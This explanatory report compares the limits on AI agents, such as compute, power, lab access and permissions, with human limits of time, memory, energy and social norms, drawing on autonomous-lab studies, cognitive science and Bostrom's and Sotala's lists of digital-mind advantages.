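# Physical and Computational Constraints on Artificial Agents Compared with Human Limits

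## What does it mean to be limited by different things?

An agent's constraints are the conditions that limit what it can achieve: how much it can remember and calculate, how much energy it uses, what it can reach and move, and what others allow it to do. People and AI systems face largely different constraints. A person has one fixed brain, a body that needs food and sleep, a lifespan of some decades, and other people to get along with. An AI system depends mainly on computing hardware, electricity, and whatever it can reach outside the computer. The comparison matters most to those who forecast what AI will do, since they usually start from what people have done.

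A person and an AI agent would face different limits in running a small biology laboratory for a year. The person sleeps for a third of the year, works at one bench at a time, and can keep only a handful of things in mind. If she breaks a leg, the experiments wait. She needs a salary, safety training, permits for some of the chemicals, a supplier who trusts the lab to pay, and colleagues to feed the cells while she is away. The AI agent does not sleep or get injured, but it needs chips and power, instruments that software can control, a person or machine to carry bottles, and an owner who lets it spend money.

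In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to a laboratory in Boston where robot arms pass plates of samples between instruments. They spent six months trying to make a test protein more cheaply in a broth of cell extract. In each round the model designed the reactions, a program checked that the equipment could physically perform them, the instruments mixed and incubated them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds and 29,527 different recipes, the cost was $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe.

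The obstacles were mostly material. Staff prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. When early results varied too widely, staff reformulated several stock solutions so that the dispensers could handle them. They also improved the DNA template and the cell extract halfway through, so part of the gain came from their work. The model proposed various enzymes that might have helped, but most were not for sale. Each reaction needed about 20 hours to incubate, so six rounds would take five days if each round's plates incubated side by side. Incubation therefore explains little of the six months. Stronger models have appeared since, but they still need people to load the machines.

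At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, robot and human limits together can delay experiments at night. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the robots keep working until a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. An alert then goes to a sleeping graduate student, who can log in from bed and look through the cameras. The robots don't need sleep, but they have to wait until the student wakes up.

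### Agents and binding constraints

In this report, an artificial agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions. This includes the system in the Boston laboratory but excludes a chatbot that answers one question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents in much the same way and adds that they work with little or no human oversight. The amount of oversight varies, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy but that there is no standard way to measure it.

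A constraint is any condition that caps what an agent can achieve on a given task in a given time. The binding constraint at any moment is the one that, if relaxed slightly, would let the agent achieve more, while relaxing any other would change nothing. For example, if a laboratory can design 10,000 experiments a week, its robots can run 1,000, and its budget buys materials for 400, it completes 400 because the budget is the binding constraint. A model that designs experiments twice as fast would add nothing. Doubling the budget would raise the total to 800, but tripling it would raise it only to 1,000, because the robots would then be the binding constraint.

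Suppliers price standard kits for people, who work slowly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and at that scale the cost of reagents becomes the limiting factor. Earlier researchers had already made the chemical ingredients so cheap that they accounted for only $60 of the $698 reagent cost, leaving cell extract and DNA template as the main expenses. Free chemical ingredients would have saved less than 9 percent, so Smith and colleagues, working in Boston, set out to lower the total.

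(Costs add up, so here every component matters at least a little. The strict definition fits best where one step has to wait for another.)

Some tasks are also no longer limited by any resource. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers. Researchers have solved the game, so a program can play it perfectly, and more hardware cannot make that program play better.

### Two families of limits, and their overlap

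Artificial agents are usually limited by compute, energy and physical access. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, or the hardware that supplies it. Physical access is the ability to sense and change things outside the computer, through people, connected equipment or robots. Humans face ecological constraints, which come from a living body and its surroundings (food, sleep, injury, distance, lifespan), and social constraints, which come from other people (norms, reputation, law, the need for cooperation).

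Human and AI limits overlap. The brain is also a computing device with a small power supply. *Less is More* (2025) traces the small number of items people can hold in mind, and the rate at which neurons operate, to the brain's tight energy budget. Laws, owners and supervisors also constrain AI systems. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built an automated laboratory that picks its own questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. Yet Ross King, the study's senior author, tells Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance and providing ethical oversight. The need for people may partly reflect what the system cannot yet do, but the oversight is a social constraint that would remain even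 if the system were much more capable.

"Computational" and "social" are better used as labels for limits than for kinds of agent, because humans and artificial agents can face both kinds of limit.

### The units

In discussions of compute, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s measures a chip's speed as the number of these operations it performs per second. Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model, which happens whenever somebody uses it. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. It is about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word article is roughly 4,000 tokens. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

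The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 3,200 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than two weeks. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, which fits with the weeks or months that Bengio and colleagues give for this stage of training. People can't shorten a doctorate in the same way by dividing the study among many students.

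### Four questions to ask of any constraint

1. What unit measures it? Kilocalories, hours of sleep, FLOP/s and watts are easy to count. Trust is not, and forecasts tend to leave out what is hard to count.
2. Is it a limit per individual or a shared budget? A limit per individual is one that each person or machine carries alone and cannot lend to another, such as the capacity of one brain. A shared budget is a stock that its owner can move between agents at will, such as the chips in a data centre. While a chemist sleeps, nobody else can use her brain. A chip that one agent leaves idle can serve another a moment later, so the number of agents depends on how the owner divides the stock.
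3. Who or what sets it? Physics, evolution, a chip manufacturer, a grid operator and a parliament all set limits, and only some of them will negotiate.
4. How fast can money, engineering or politics relax it? Dubai had almost no fresh water and now supplies a large city from desalination plants. The residents need as much to drink as people ever did. Engineering relaxed the supply and left the need alone, which is common with ecological constraints.

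The table applies these questions to both kinds of agent. The speeds in its last column are rough.

| Limit | Agent | Unit | Individual or shared | Set by | How fast it relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Person | Items in mind, hours of attention | Individual | Evolution, upbringing | Hardly at all; study improves its use over years |
| Thinking | Artificial | FLOP/s, bytes of memory | Shared | Chip supply, owner's budget | Minutes to rent, years to build |
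| Upkeep | Person | Kilocalories, hours of sleep, years of life | Individual | Metabolism, ageing | Decades, if ever |
| Upkeep | Artificial | Watts | Shared | Power plants, grid | Months to years |
| Reach | Person | One body, two hands | Individual | Anatomy, distance | Hours, by travel or tools |
| Reach | Artificial | Hours of instruments, robots or helpers | Shared, but each serves one job at a time | Equipment owners, pace of the process | Days to years |
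| Rules | Person | Permits, trust | Reputation individual, law common to all | Other people | Days to generations |
| Rules | Artificial | Access rights, permits | Often common to all copies | Developers, operators, law | Minutes for a setting, years for a statute |

The largest difference, shown in the fourth column, is that thinking, upkeep and reach are limited per individual for people but are shared budgets for artificial agents, though sharing them involves some friction. The rows on rules fit this distinction badly because a law can't be used up and can bind a million copies of an agent as easily as one.

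### No agent is without limits

Like people, software agents face physical limits, not just expenses. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, defines a physically realizable agent as any physical system that can observe, intervene and store internal states. Because such a system is part of the universe, its memory, compute and bandwidth are finite. Storing information takes up physical capacity, processing it uses energy and happens at a limited rate, and the channel between the agent and its environment carries a limited amount of information. An agent without these bounds would need infinite energy and infinite size.

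The memory bound means that an agent, whether a chemist or a language model, has to discard most of the detail in what it observes and work with a summary. An agent learns that one thing leads to another by meeting the same situation repeatedly, and raw observations almost never repeat. Li estimates the chance of seeing any observation twice as about 1 − exp(−T²/2N), where T is the number of observations in a lifetime and N is the number of possible ones. A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰. At 30 pictures a second for 80 years, T is about 8 × 10¹⁰, and the chance of any repeat is around two in a billion. Real pictures are not random, so the true chance is higher, but an agent with any eye or sensor of realistic size would still have to summarize.

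For the compute bound Li uses a result from thermodynamics, the Landauer limit: erasing one bit of information must release at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T now stands for the absolute temperature. A device that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Present-day chips work far below their own version of that ceiling. The limit is real and at the moment it binds nothing, and arguments from "the laws of physics" often skip that second half. (Li goes on to derive the necessity of language and logic from these bounds. That step needs further postulates, and the three bounds stand without it.)

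*The Singularity May Be Near* quotes Roman Yampolskiy as writing that any software relies on hardware for its memory, communication and processing, and that no future hardware will escape the theoretical limits. Few people dispute this. The disagreement is about which limit an agent will hit first on a particular task, and how far away that limit is.

### The human yardstick

Forecasters measure machines against people. Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. They also report that AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medal in 2025. Olympiad contestants sit two papers of four and a half hours each, alone and without reference books. These rules make the contest fair between teenagers, who each have only one brain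 to work with, but the contest is much less informative about a system whose owner can decide how much compute to use on each problem.

Judging machines by human standards can also overstate their abilities. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents in digital and physical settings, describes a 2025 study in which good answers to questions about a scientific field did not reliably predict competence in the laboratory. Inferring lab skill from an exam score is safer with people, because someone who knows chemistry has usually practiced it in a teaching lab. A person's score therefore suggests abilities that the exam didn't test, and a language model with the same score may lack them.

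*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's competence separately from how closely its constraints resemble human ones. Two systems can perform equally well but differ in what they sense, how they can act, how much energy and memory they have, and what timescale they work on. The paper sets out a research agenda, so there is no agreed scale yet for closeness to human constraints, but the distinction is useful even without one.

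*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) reduces human limits to limited time, computation and communication. People achieved what they did under these limits, but the record seldom shows which one set the pace. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At that rate, a researcher's year would take under four days. Dividing by 100 is right for the weeks she spent weighing powders, but wrong for a reaction that takes 20 hours whoever starts it, or a delivery that takes a month. A forecaster has to know how much of the year went to work that a machine could speed up, and how much to waiting, before applying a human figure to a machine.

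## How do body, brain and society limit what people can do?

People have little time to learn, cannot enlarge their brains, and cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Griffiths argues that much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence is a way of coping with these three limits. A system without these limits would have less reason to think as people do.

### Time, computation and communication

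An 80-year life contains about 700,000 hours, and people sleep through a third of them. Griffiths estimates that people have well under a million hours of experience to learn from. A 40-year career at 1,800 hours a year adds up to 72,000 hours. People also have to learn some things quickly, such as how to recognize a tiger, because they would not survive thousands of encounters.

The length of a life also affects when exploring is most useful. Someone spending a year in a city has much more reason to try unknown restaurants in the first week than in the last, when she has few dinners left to use what she learns. Griffiths applies this reasoning to a whole life and suggests it may help explain childhood, when people explore most.

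To learn from few examples, a learner needs inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that influences its conclusions. A newborn gazelle can run soon after birth because most of the learning happened through evolution. People who build AI systems can often collect more data instead. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on over 400 billion tokens. A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need about 3,800 years to say that much. Griffiths gets more than 5,000 years because he counts each token as a whole word. By age 20, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a review of research on language and perception.

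A computer scientist who is short of time can add processors. A person has to get by with the brain she has, and Griffiths thinks this is why people break problems into subgoals. His example is the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have shown that no scrambled cube is more than 20 moves from solved, but the shortest solutions have little structure that anyone could learn, and Griffiths pictures them as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. The human method wastes 30 moves and fits in a booklet. (The complete table is an idealization. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so at one byte each it would fill 43 million one-terabyte drives.)

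The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that *Less is More* uses for a similar argument, shows the advantage of a compact method. Moving a stack of N discs from one peg to another takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three discs take at least 7 and ten take at least 1,023. The rules are the same for any number of discs, so a player who understands them can handle a stack she has never seen.

Communication is the remaining limit. If a tiger kills a person, what she had learned about tigers is lost unless she had told someone. Griffiths points out that the same accident would matter much less for a system that could pass its data to another copy of itself. People have to rely on language, teaching and writing, which are slow and inexact. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* describes research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100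 people, although each person assumed the others meant the same thing.

These limits make one another worse. A slow brain matters more because people have limited time, and a short life matters more because nobody begins with everything the last person knew. Having a thousand people work on a hard problem helps less than it could because they have to explain things to one another.

Griffiths acknowledges that all vertebrates live under these limits. Goats, for example, also have short lives and separate brains, but they have no schools. The limits can therefore explain why human solutions take the form they do, but not why people found them. The article is theoretical and reports no new experiment, but engineers could test a prediction that follows from it. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth faces similar limits, so a well-designed one should learn and plan somewhat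 as people do.

### Decisions that are good enough

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the time and mental capacity to choose as the standard theory assumed, by finding the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His alternative, bounded rationality, holds that a sensible strategy has to suit both the surroundings and the limits of the mind. One such strategy is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of a person who may pick one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the remaining five.

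How good is good enough? Lieder and Griffiths answer with a formula that subtracts the cost of thinking from the value of the decision. The best rule of thumb h, among those a given brain can carry out, is the one that maximizes

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

Here u(result) is the value of the rule's result, t is how long the rule takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it occupies, and λ is the value a unit of those resources could produce elsewhere per unit of time. E is the average over possible outcomes.

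Suppose that studying all seven gambles takes 70 seconds and leads to an average win of $8.50, while satisficing takes 20 seconds and leads to $7.50. If a second of full attention is worth one cent, the thorough method nets $7.80 and satisficing $7.30. At three cents a second, the thorough method nets $6.40 and satisficing $6.90. Satisficing is therefore the better choice for a busy person whose attention is worth more than two cents a second, but an observer who ignored the value of her attention would call her irrational.

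People do not work through this equation before each choice. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced rules that come close to solving it. Their account may also resolve a puzzle that Griffiths describes, which is why people disappoint psychologists, who catalogue their errors, but impress computer scientists, who know how hard it is to build anything that handles so many different problems. Both reactions make sense if people make very good use of limited computational resources.

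The evidence is mixed on whether people are resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of their limited time and mental capacity. In some experiments, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and they earn the most by balancing speed against accuracy. They tend to collect more evidence than the best strategy would. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Under their method, researchers revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes when a prediction fails, so a good fit is stronger evidence when someone has measured these separately.

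### What the brain can hold, spend and put out

The brain is usually said to run on 20 watts, less than a single AI chip. In the 1940s, Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt found a way to measure its power use in living people. Their volunteers breathed a little nitrous oxide, and the speed at which the gas built up in blood entering and leaving the brain gave the blood flow. Comparing the oxygen in the same two places then showed that the brain used about 3.3 millilitres a minute for every 100 grams of tissue, or 46 millilitres a minute for a 1.4-kilogram brain. Burning sugar releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain runs on roughly 16 watts, which most writers round up to 20. Hard thinking raises the figure by only a few percent.

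The brain uses much of this power to send signals. Communication between neurons in the human cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, so a brain with limited power has to compress what it sends.

Working memory, the store that people use while thinking, holds about four chunks. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel (1997) flashed coloured squares on a screen for a tenth of a second, waited just under a second, and showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed. People rarely made mistakes with up to three squares and did steadily worse with four or more. In a version that asks about a single square, researchers estimate capacity by multiplying the number of squares by the rate of correctly detected changes minus the rate of false alarms. Somebody who sees eight squares, notices 70 percent of the changes and wrongly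 reports a change in 20 percent of the trials without one has a capacity of 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4. Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed many such tests and also estimated capacity at about four chunks. Researchers still dispute whether the store has a fixed number of slots or a limited amount of attention that people divide among all the items.

A chunk can be large. For most Americans the letters F, B and I make one chunk. Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student for more than 200 hours until he could repeat about 80 digits after hearing them once. He was a keen runner and remembered the digits as race times. When they gave him letters instead, he managed about six. Practice had made his chunks of digits bigger without enlarging the store itself.

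Researchers measure the speed of behaviour in bits per second, using a unit from information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In 1952, William Hick measured people's reaction times while varying the number of choices. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that reaction time increased linearly with the logarithm of that number, which suggested that people take in information at a constant rate. Paul Fitts later found a fairly constant rate for aimed movements too.

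Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used measurements from many activities to estimate that people process information at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits per second. She slows down sharply when typing random letters, which she can't predict. The rate is similar in a task that doesn't require fast fingers, the study phase in which some competitors inspect a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded.

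| Activity | Performance | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Ordinary reading | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | Half a second at a time | 30–50 |

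The rates differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Part of the spread comes from the method. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second for listening to English and quote 39 for speech in 17 languages, largely because the two estimates account for predictability to different degrees. Both figures are tiny compared with the capacity of the senses. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on roughly one in every hundred million bits that reach them.

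Their critics object mainly to what the figure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and calls that part of the argument "pretty airtight". The figure depends in large part on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not, though that difference could matter to a pianist.

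It is also unclear how much people learn without noticing. Someone who memorized things day and night for 100 years at 10 bits per second would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, estimates that a four-year-old has already received about 10¹⁵ bytes, or a million gigabytes, through the eyes. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning extracts very little from this visual input. For example, kittens raised among vertical stripes adapt their visual system to a narrower range of angles, which amounts to about two bits. But this example concerns only one property of images, so it does not show how much a child picks up about faces, objects and how things fall.

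The rate also does not measure how much thinking goes into an answer. A mathematician who spends a year on a yes-or-no question and answers it correctly has conveyed one bit. The rate does limit how fast people can take in instructions, make distinct choices and report results, which matters for anyone who has to supervise a faster system.

People also think about one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest this may be because brains evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place, but they regard the slowness of human thought as unexplained.

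### Food, time and risk

The brain's 20 watts come out of the body's total energy budget. In *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012) measured that budget among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt and gather on foot with bows, small axes and digging sticks. Thirty adults drank water containing heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen only in water, but the oxygen in both water and exhaled carbon dioxide. The researchers tracked the two in urine samples over 11 days to calculate how much carbon dioxide each person had produced, and therefore how much energy they had used.

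Hadza men used 2,649 kilocalories a day and women 1,877, or about 128 and 91 watts. A 20-watt brain takes 16 percent of the men's energy use and 22 percent of the women's. The men walked 11.4 kilometres a day and the women 5.8, but Pontzer and colleagues found that the Hadza used no more energy than Europeans and Americans after adjusting for body size. People who walked further didn't use more energy either. Pontzer and colleagues propose that daily energy use is an evolved trait that depends little on how people live. The limit seems to be flexible, since farming populations in Bolivia, Nigeria and Gambia used more energy than expected for their body size.

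A person on such a budget also needs time to find food. *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) compared foraging people with other great apes. Hadza men use 709 kilocalories a day getting and preparing food, while male apes use between 152 and 293. The apes get at least as much food for each kilocalorie they use, but people need less time. Adults in 14 hunter-gatherer populations worked an average of 4.5 hours a day for their food, compared with 7 to 8 hours for the apes. People work harder for less of the day and seek richer foods that are difficult to get.

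This way of living is risky. Hadza men rarely succeed in killing large animals, and plants make up most of the diet, according to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*. Suppose a hunter makes a large kill on one day in thirty. He then has a 79 percent chance of making no large kill in a week. If ten such hunters share their meat, the chance that none of them makes one that week is only 9 percent. Kraft and colleagues argue that people could forage like this only because they shared food and divided the work.

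(The Hadza are an imperfect guide to the distant past. *Hunter-Gatherers in context*, a camera survey of an area where they hunt, found many livestock and few wild animals, so hunters may once have done better.)

When people share food, the ecological constraint of finding enough to eat becomes partly social. An injured forager can eat if others feed her, which depends on how they regard her. Children also depend on adults for food for many years.

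### Norms, reputation and punishment

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, such as sharing meat. A reputation is what others believe about how someone has behaved, and it affects whether they will help, hire or marry that person. Reputation may also explain some of the hunting. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* cites evidence from several foraging societies that men tend to favour activities that raise their standing among other men. If so, a man who hunts giraffes does it partly for respect as well as for the insurance that Kraft and colleagues describe.

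Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter wanted to know whether people will pay to enforce cooperation even when they gain nothing from it. For *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), they put 240 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round every member received 20 units of money and chose how many, g, to put into a common project. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 units to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 units but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. A member's income was

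20 − g + 0.4 × (the group's total contribution)

Each of the four members earned 32 if they all gave everything and kept 20 if they all gave nothing. A member who gave nothing while the other three gave everything earned 44 and left them with 24 each.

The students played six rounds like this and six in which they could see what the others had given and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three from its target. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two students met twice, which meant that nobody could build a reputation or benefit if someone they had punished later gave more. Even so, 84 percent of the students punished someone at least once, and most of the punishment fell on people who had given less than average. In the last round without punishment, 59 percent gave nothing, while in the last round with it, 39 percent gave all 20 units and 78 percent gave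 at least 15.

In an earlier version, published in 2000, some groups kept the same members for ten rounds. When punishment was available, about four in five members of these groups gave everything in the final round.

Each unit spent on punishment destroys four in all, which can leave a group poorer in a short game. But when Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) ran the game for 50 rounds, the gains from cooperation outweighed the cost. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the experiment in 16 cities, and in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished people who had given more than the punisher had. People use punishment to enforce whatever their group cares about. The participants in these experiments were students playing for modest sums, and outside the laboratory people more often gossip about a free rider or stop inviting him.

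### How groups exceed any single mind

Many social constraints restrict people in one way and let them do more in another. Sharing norms require a successful hunter to give away much of his meat, but they also let him attempt another risky hunt tomorrow, because others will share with him if he fails. A scientist has to satisfy referees and describe her methods, and in return she can build on results from thousands of strangers without repeating their experiments. Griffiths describes journals and corporations as ways around the limits of a single brain and a single life. Division of labour lets each member learn from more data about fewer things, and writing preserves the results after the member dies.

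Groups can also make inferences that none of their members make. Griffiths illustrates this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

p(h | all data so far) ∝ p(new data | h) × p(h | earlier data)

The probability of a hypothesis after new data is proportional to its earlier probability times how well it predicted the data. A computer can approximate this calculation by keeping many hypotheses, weighting each by how well it predicted the data, and drawing the next set in proportion to the weights. Griffiths compares this to a society in which each person holds one hypothesis and members of the next generation choose whom to learn from.

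In a hypothetical village of 100 fishers, half use worms as bait and half use bread. Worms bring a catch on 60 percent of days and bread on 30 percent. If young fishers copy their elders in proportion to success, worm users outnumber bread users two to one in the first generation, four to one in the second and eight to one in the third, when 89 of the 100 use worms. This copying carries out a probability calculation across the village, without any villager needing to understand probability. Real learners also copy the rich, the popular and their own parents, so a village can settle on bread even though worms work better.

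This process, in which each generation adds to the knowledge it received, is called cumulative culture. Kraft and colleagues think the hours that foragers saved contributed to it, because people could spend them together in camp, talking and making things. They infer this from how people use their time today. A clearer case comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children arrived at a newly expanded school with only the gestures they had used at home. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, two successive groups of pupils turned these into a language with its own grammar.

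People entering a profession still have to learn by reading, watching and listening. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 1.1 billion words in 40 years, less than half a percent of the text used to train GPT-3. Training each new member of a profession therefore takes years, and when an expert retires, the profession loses whatever she knew but never wrote down or taught.

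## Which human limits does software escape, and what does it depend on instead?

A company can duplicate an AI model by copying its files, whereas training another human expert takes years. Writers on AI listed advantages like this long before today's models existed. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorted them into four categories: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as bias. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named ten in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The two lists overlap heavily and fit into six groups.

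| Group | Bostrom | Sotala |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster elements, faster internal signals | Serial processing power |
| Size | More elements, more storage | Parallel power, memory |
| Copying | Duplicability | Copyability |
| Memory sharing | Memory sharing | Better communication, transfer of skills |
| Common goals | Goal coordination | Perfect co-operation |
| Editability | Editability, new modules and algorithms | Better algorithms, new modules, adjustable motivation, fewer biases |

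Bostrom's remaining item, reliability and lifespan, depends on what an agent needs to keep running. Both authors wrote about hypothetical minds, but researchers can test much of what they expected on the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Speed

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Bostrom concludes that anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so brains must work in parallel and are bad at long chains of calculation. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than people, given enough hardware.

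A processor cycles far faster than a neuron fires, but each cycle achieves very little. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and it performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. At 2 GHz and one operation per cycle, that would take 100 seconds. AI chips are much faster because they perform hundreds of thousands of operations in each cycle. Like the brain, they rely on parallel work, and the amount of arithmetic uses up most of their advantage in cycle speed.

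In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They produced 140 million tokens in two weeks. If all 16 ran throughout, each averaged about 7 tokens a second, or 325 words a minute, which is less than three times the speed of an advanced typist. The average includes time spent waiting for tests, and models write faster when they aren't waiting.

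Speed can also be measured over a whole task. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude through a calculation in theoretical physics and producing a paper in two weeks, when he estimates it would usually take a year. That is about 26 times as fast, though on only one project.

Amdahl's law shows why even an enormous speed-up in thinking might do no better. If a fraction f of a job runs n times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

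1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Sotala applies Amdahl's law to adding processors, but the arithmetic also works for a faster thinker. If thinking takes up 95 percent of a project and waiting for experiments takes up 5 percent, thinking ten million times faster makes the project only 20 times faster. Sotala also mentions computer scientist John Gustafson's counterpoint that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems, so the gain may appear as more detailed work instead of an earlier finish.

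### Size

Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres per second and between computers at up to the speed of light. Bostrom calculates that if a signal has to cross a system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can occupy at most 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. Signal speed does not currently limit the size of either. The human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, roughly a hundredth of the maximum Bostrom calculates, so something else, such as the skull or the food supply, must have stopped its growth.

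People can hold about four chunks in working memory, whereas a language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. Carlini's agents took in 2 billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words, in two weeks. That is more than someone could read in a 40-year career, although the agents processed the same text repeatedly, so much less of it was new. The window also fills with irrelevant text, so Carlini had to design his tests to print only a few lines and save the rest to a file.

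### Copying, and what a copy lacks

People usually need two or three decades before they can do productive work, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. The only cost of copying a digital mind is access to the hardware that runs it. This prediction has held up well. Carlini's project used nearly 2,000 separate sessions, each able to program from the start.

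A copy has the same weights as the original, so it has everything the model learned in training. It lacks whatever other copies have experienced since, because developers usually fix the weights before release. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) says that in many organizations an agent is therefore "as capable on its last day as it was on its first". An owner can also copy the text in the context window, which gives the new agent a full record of one conversation or project so far. Carlini instead started each agent with no knowledge of the project. The agents spent a lot of time getting oriented, so he told them to keep notes for their successors.

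Copying also leaves out everything that was never inside the model, such as its passwords, its budget, and the robot it was controlling.

### Memory sharing

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronize their databases, so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. The most direct way to do this would be to train the new experience into the weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages older abilities that depend on the same weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models with 1 to 7 billion weights got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension as their training on new tasks continued. Another study it cites found that some of the apparent forgetting is recoverable.

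Many researchers now store the lessons outside the model instead. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent looks up a written skill, uses it, and revises it based on the result, while the model's weights stay fixed. This is close to what Sotala meant by the transfer of skills.

Tablan and colleagues tested whether such notes help. Their agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent saved a short rule to a memory store. Agents running on Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 1.6 times as often as agents without memory when they were told only whether each attempt had worked, and 2.6 times as often when they were also given the correct actions after a failure. Notes written by one model also helped the other. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points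 with notes from Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by 7 with notes from Mistral Large.
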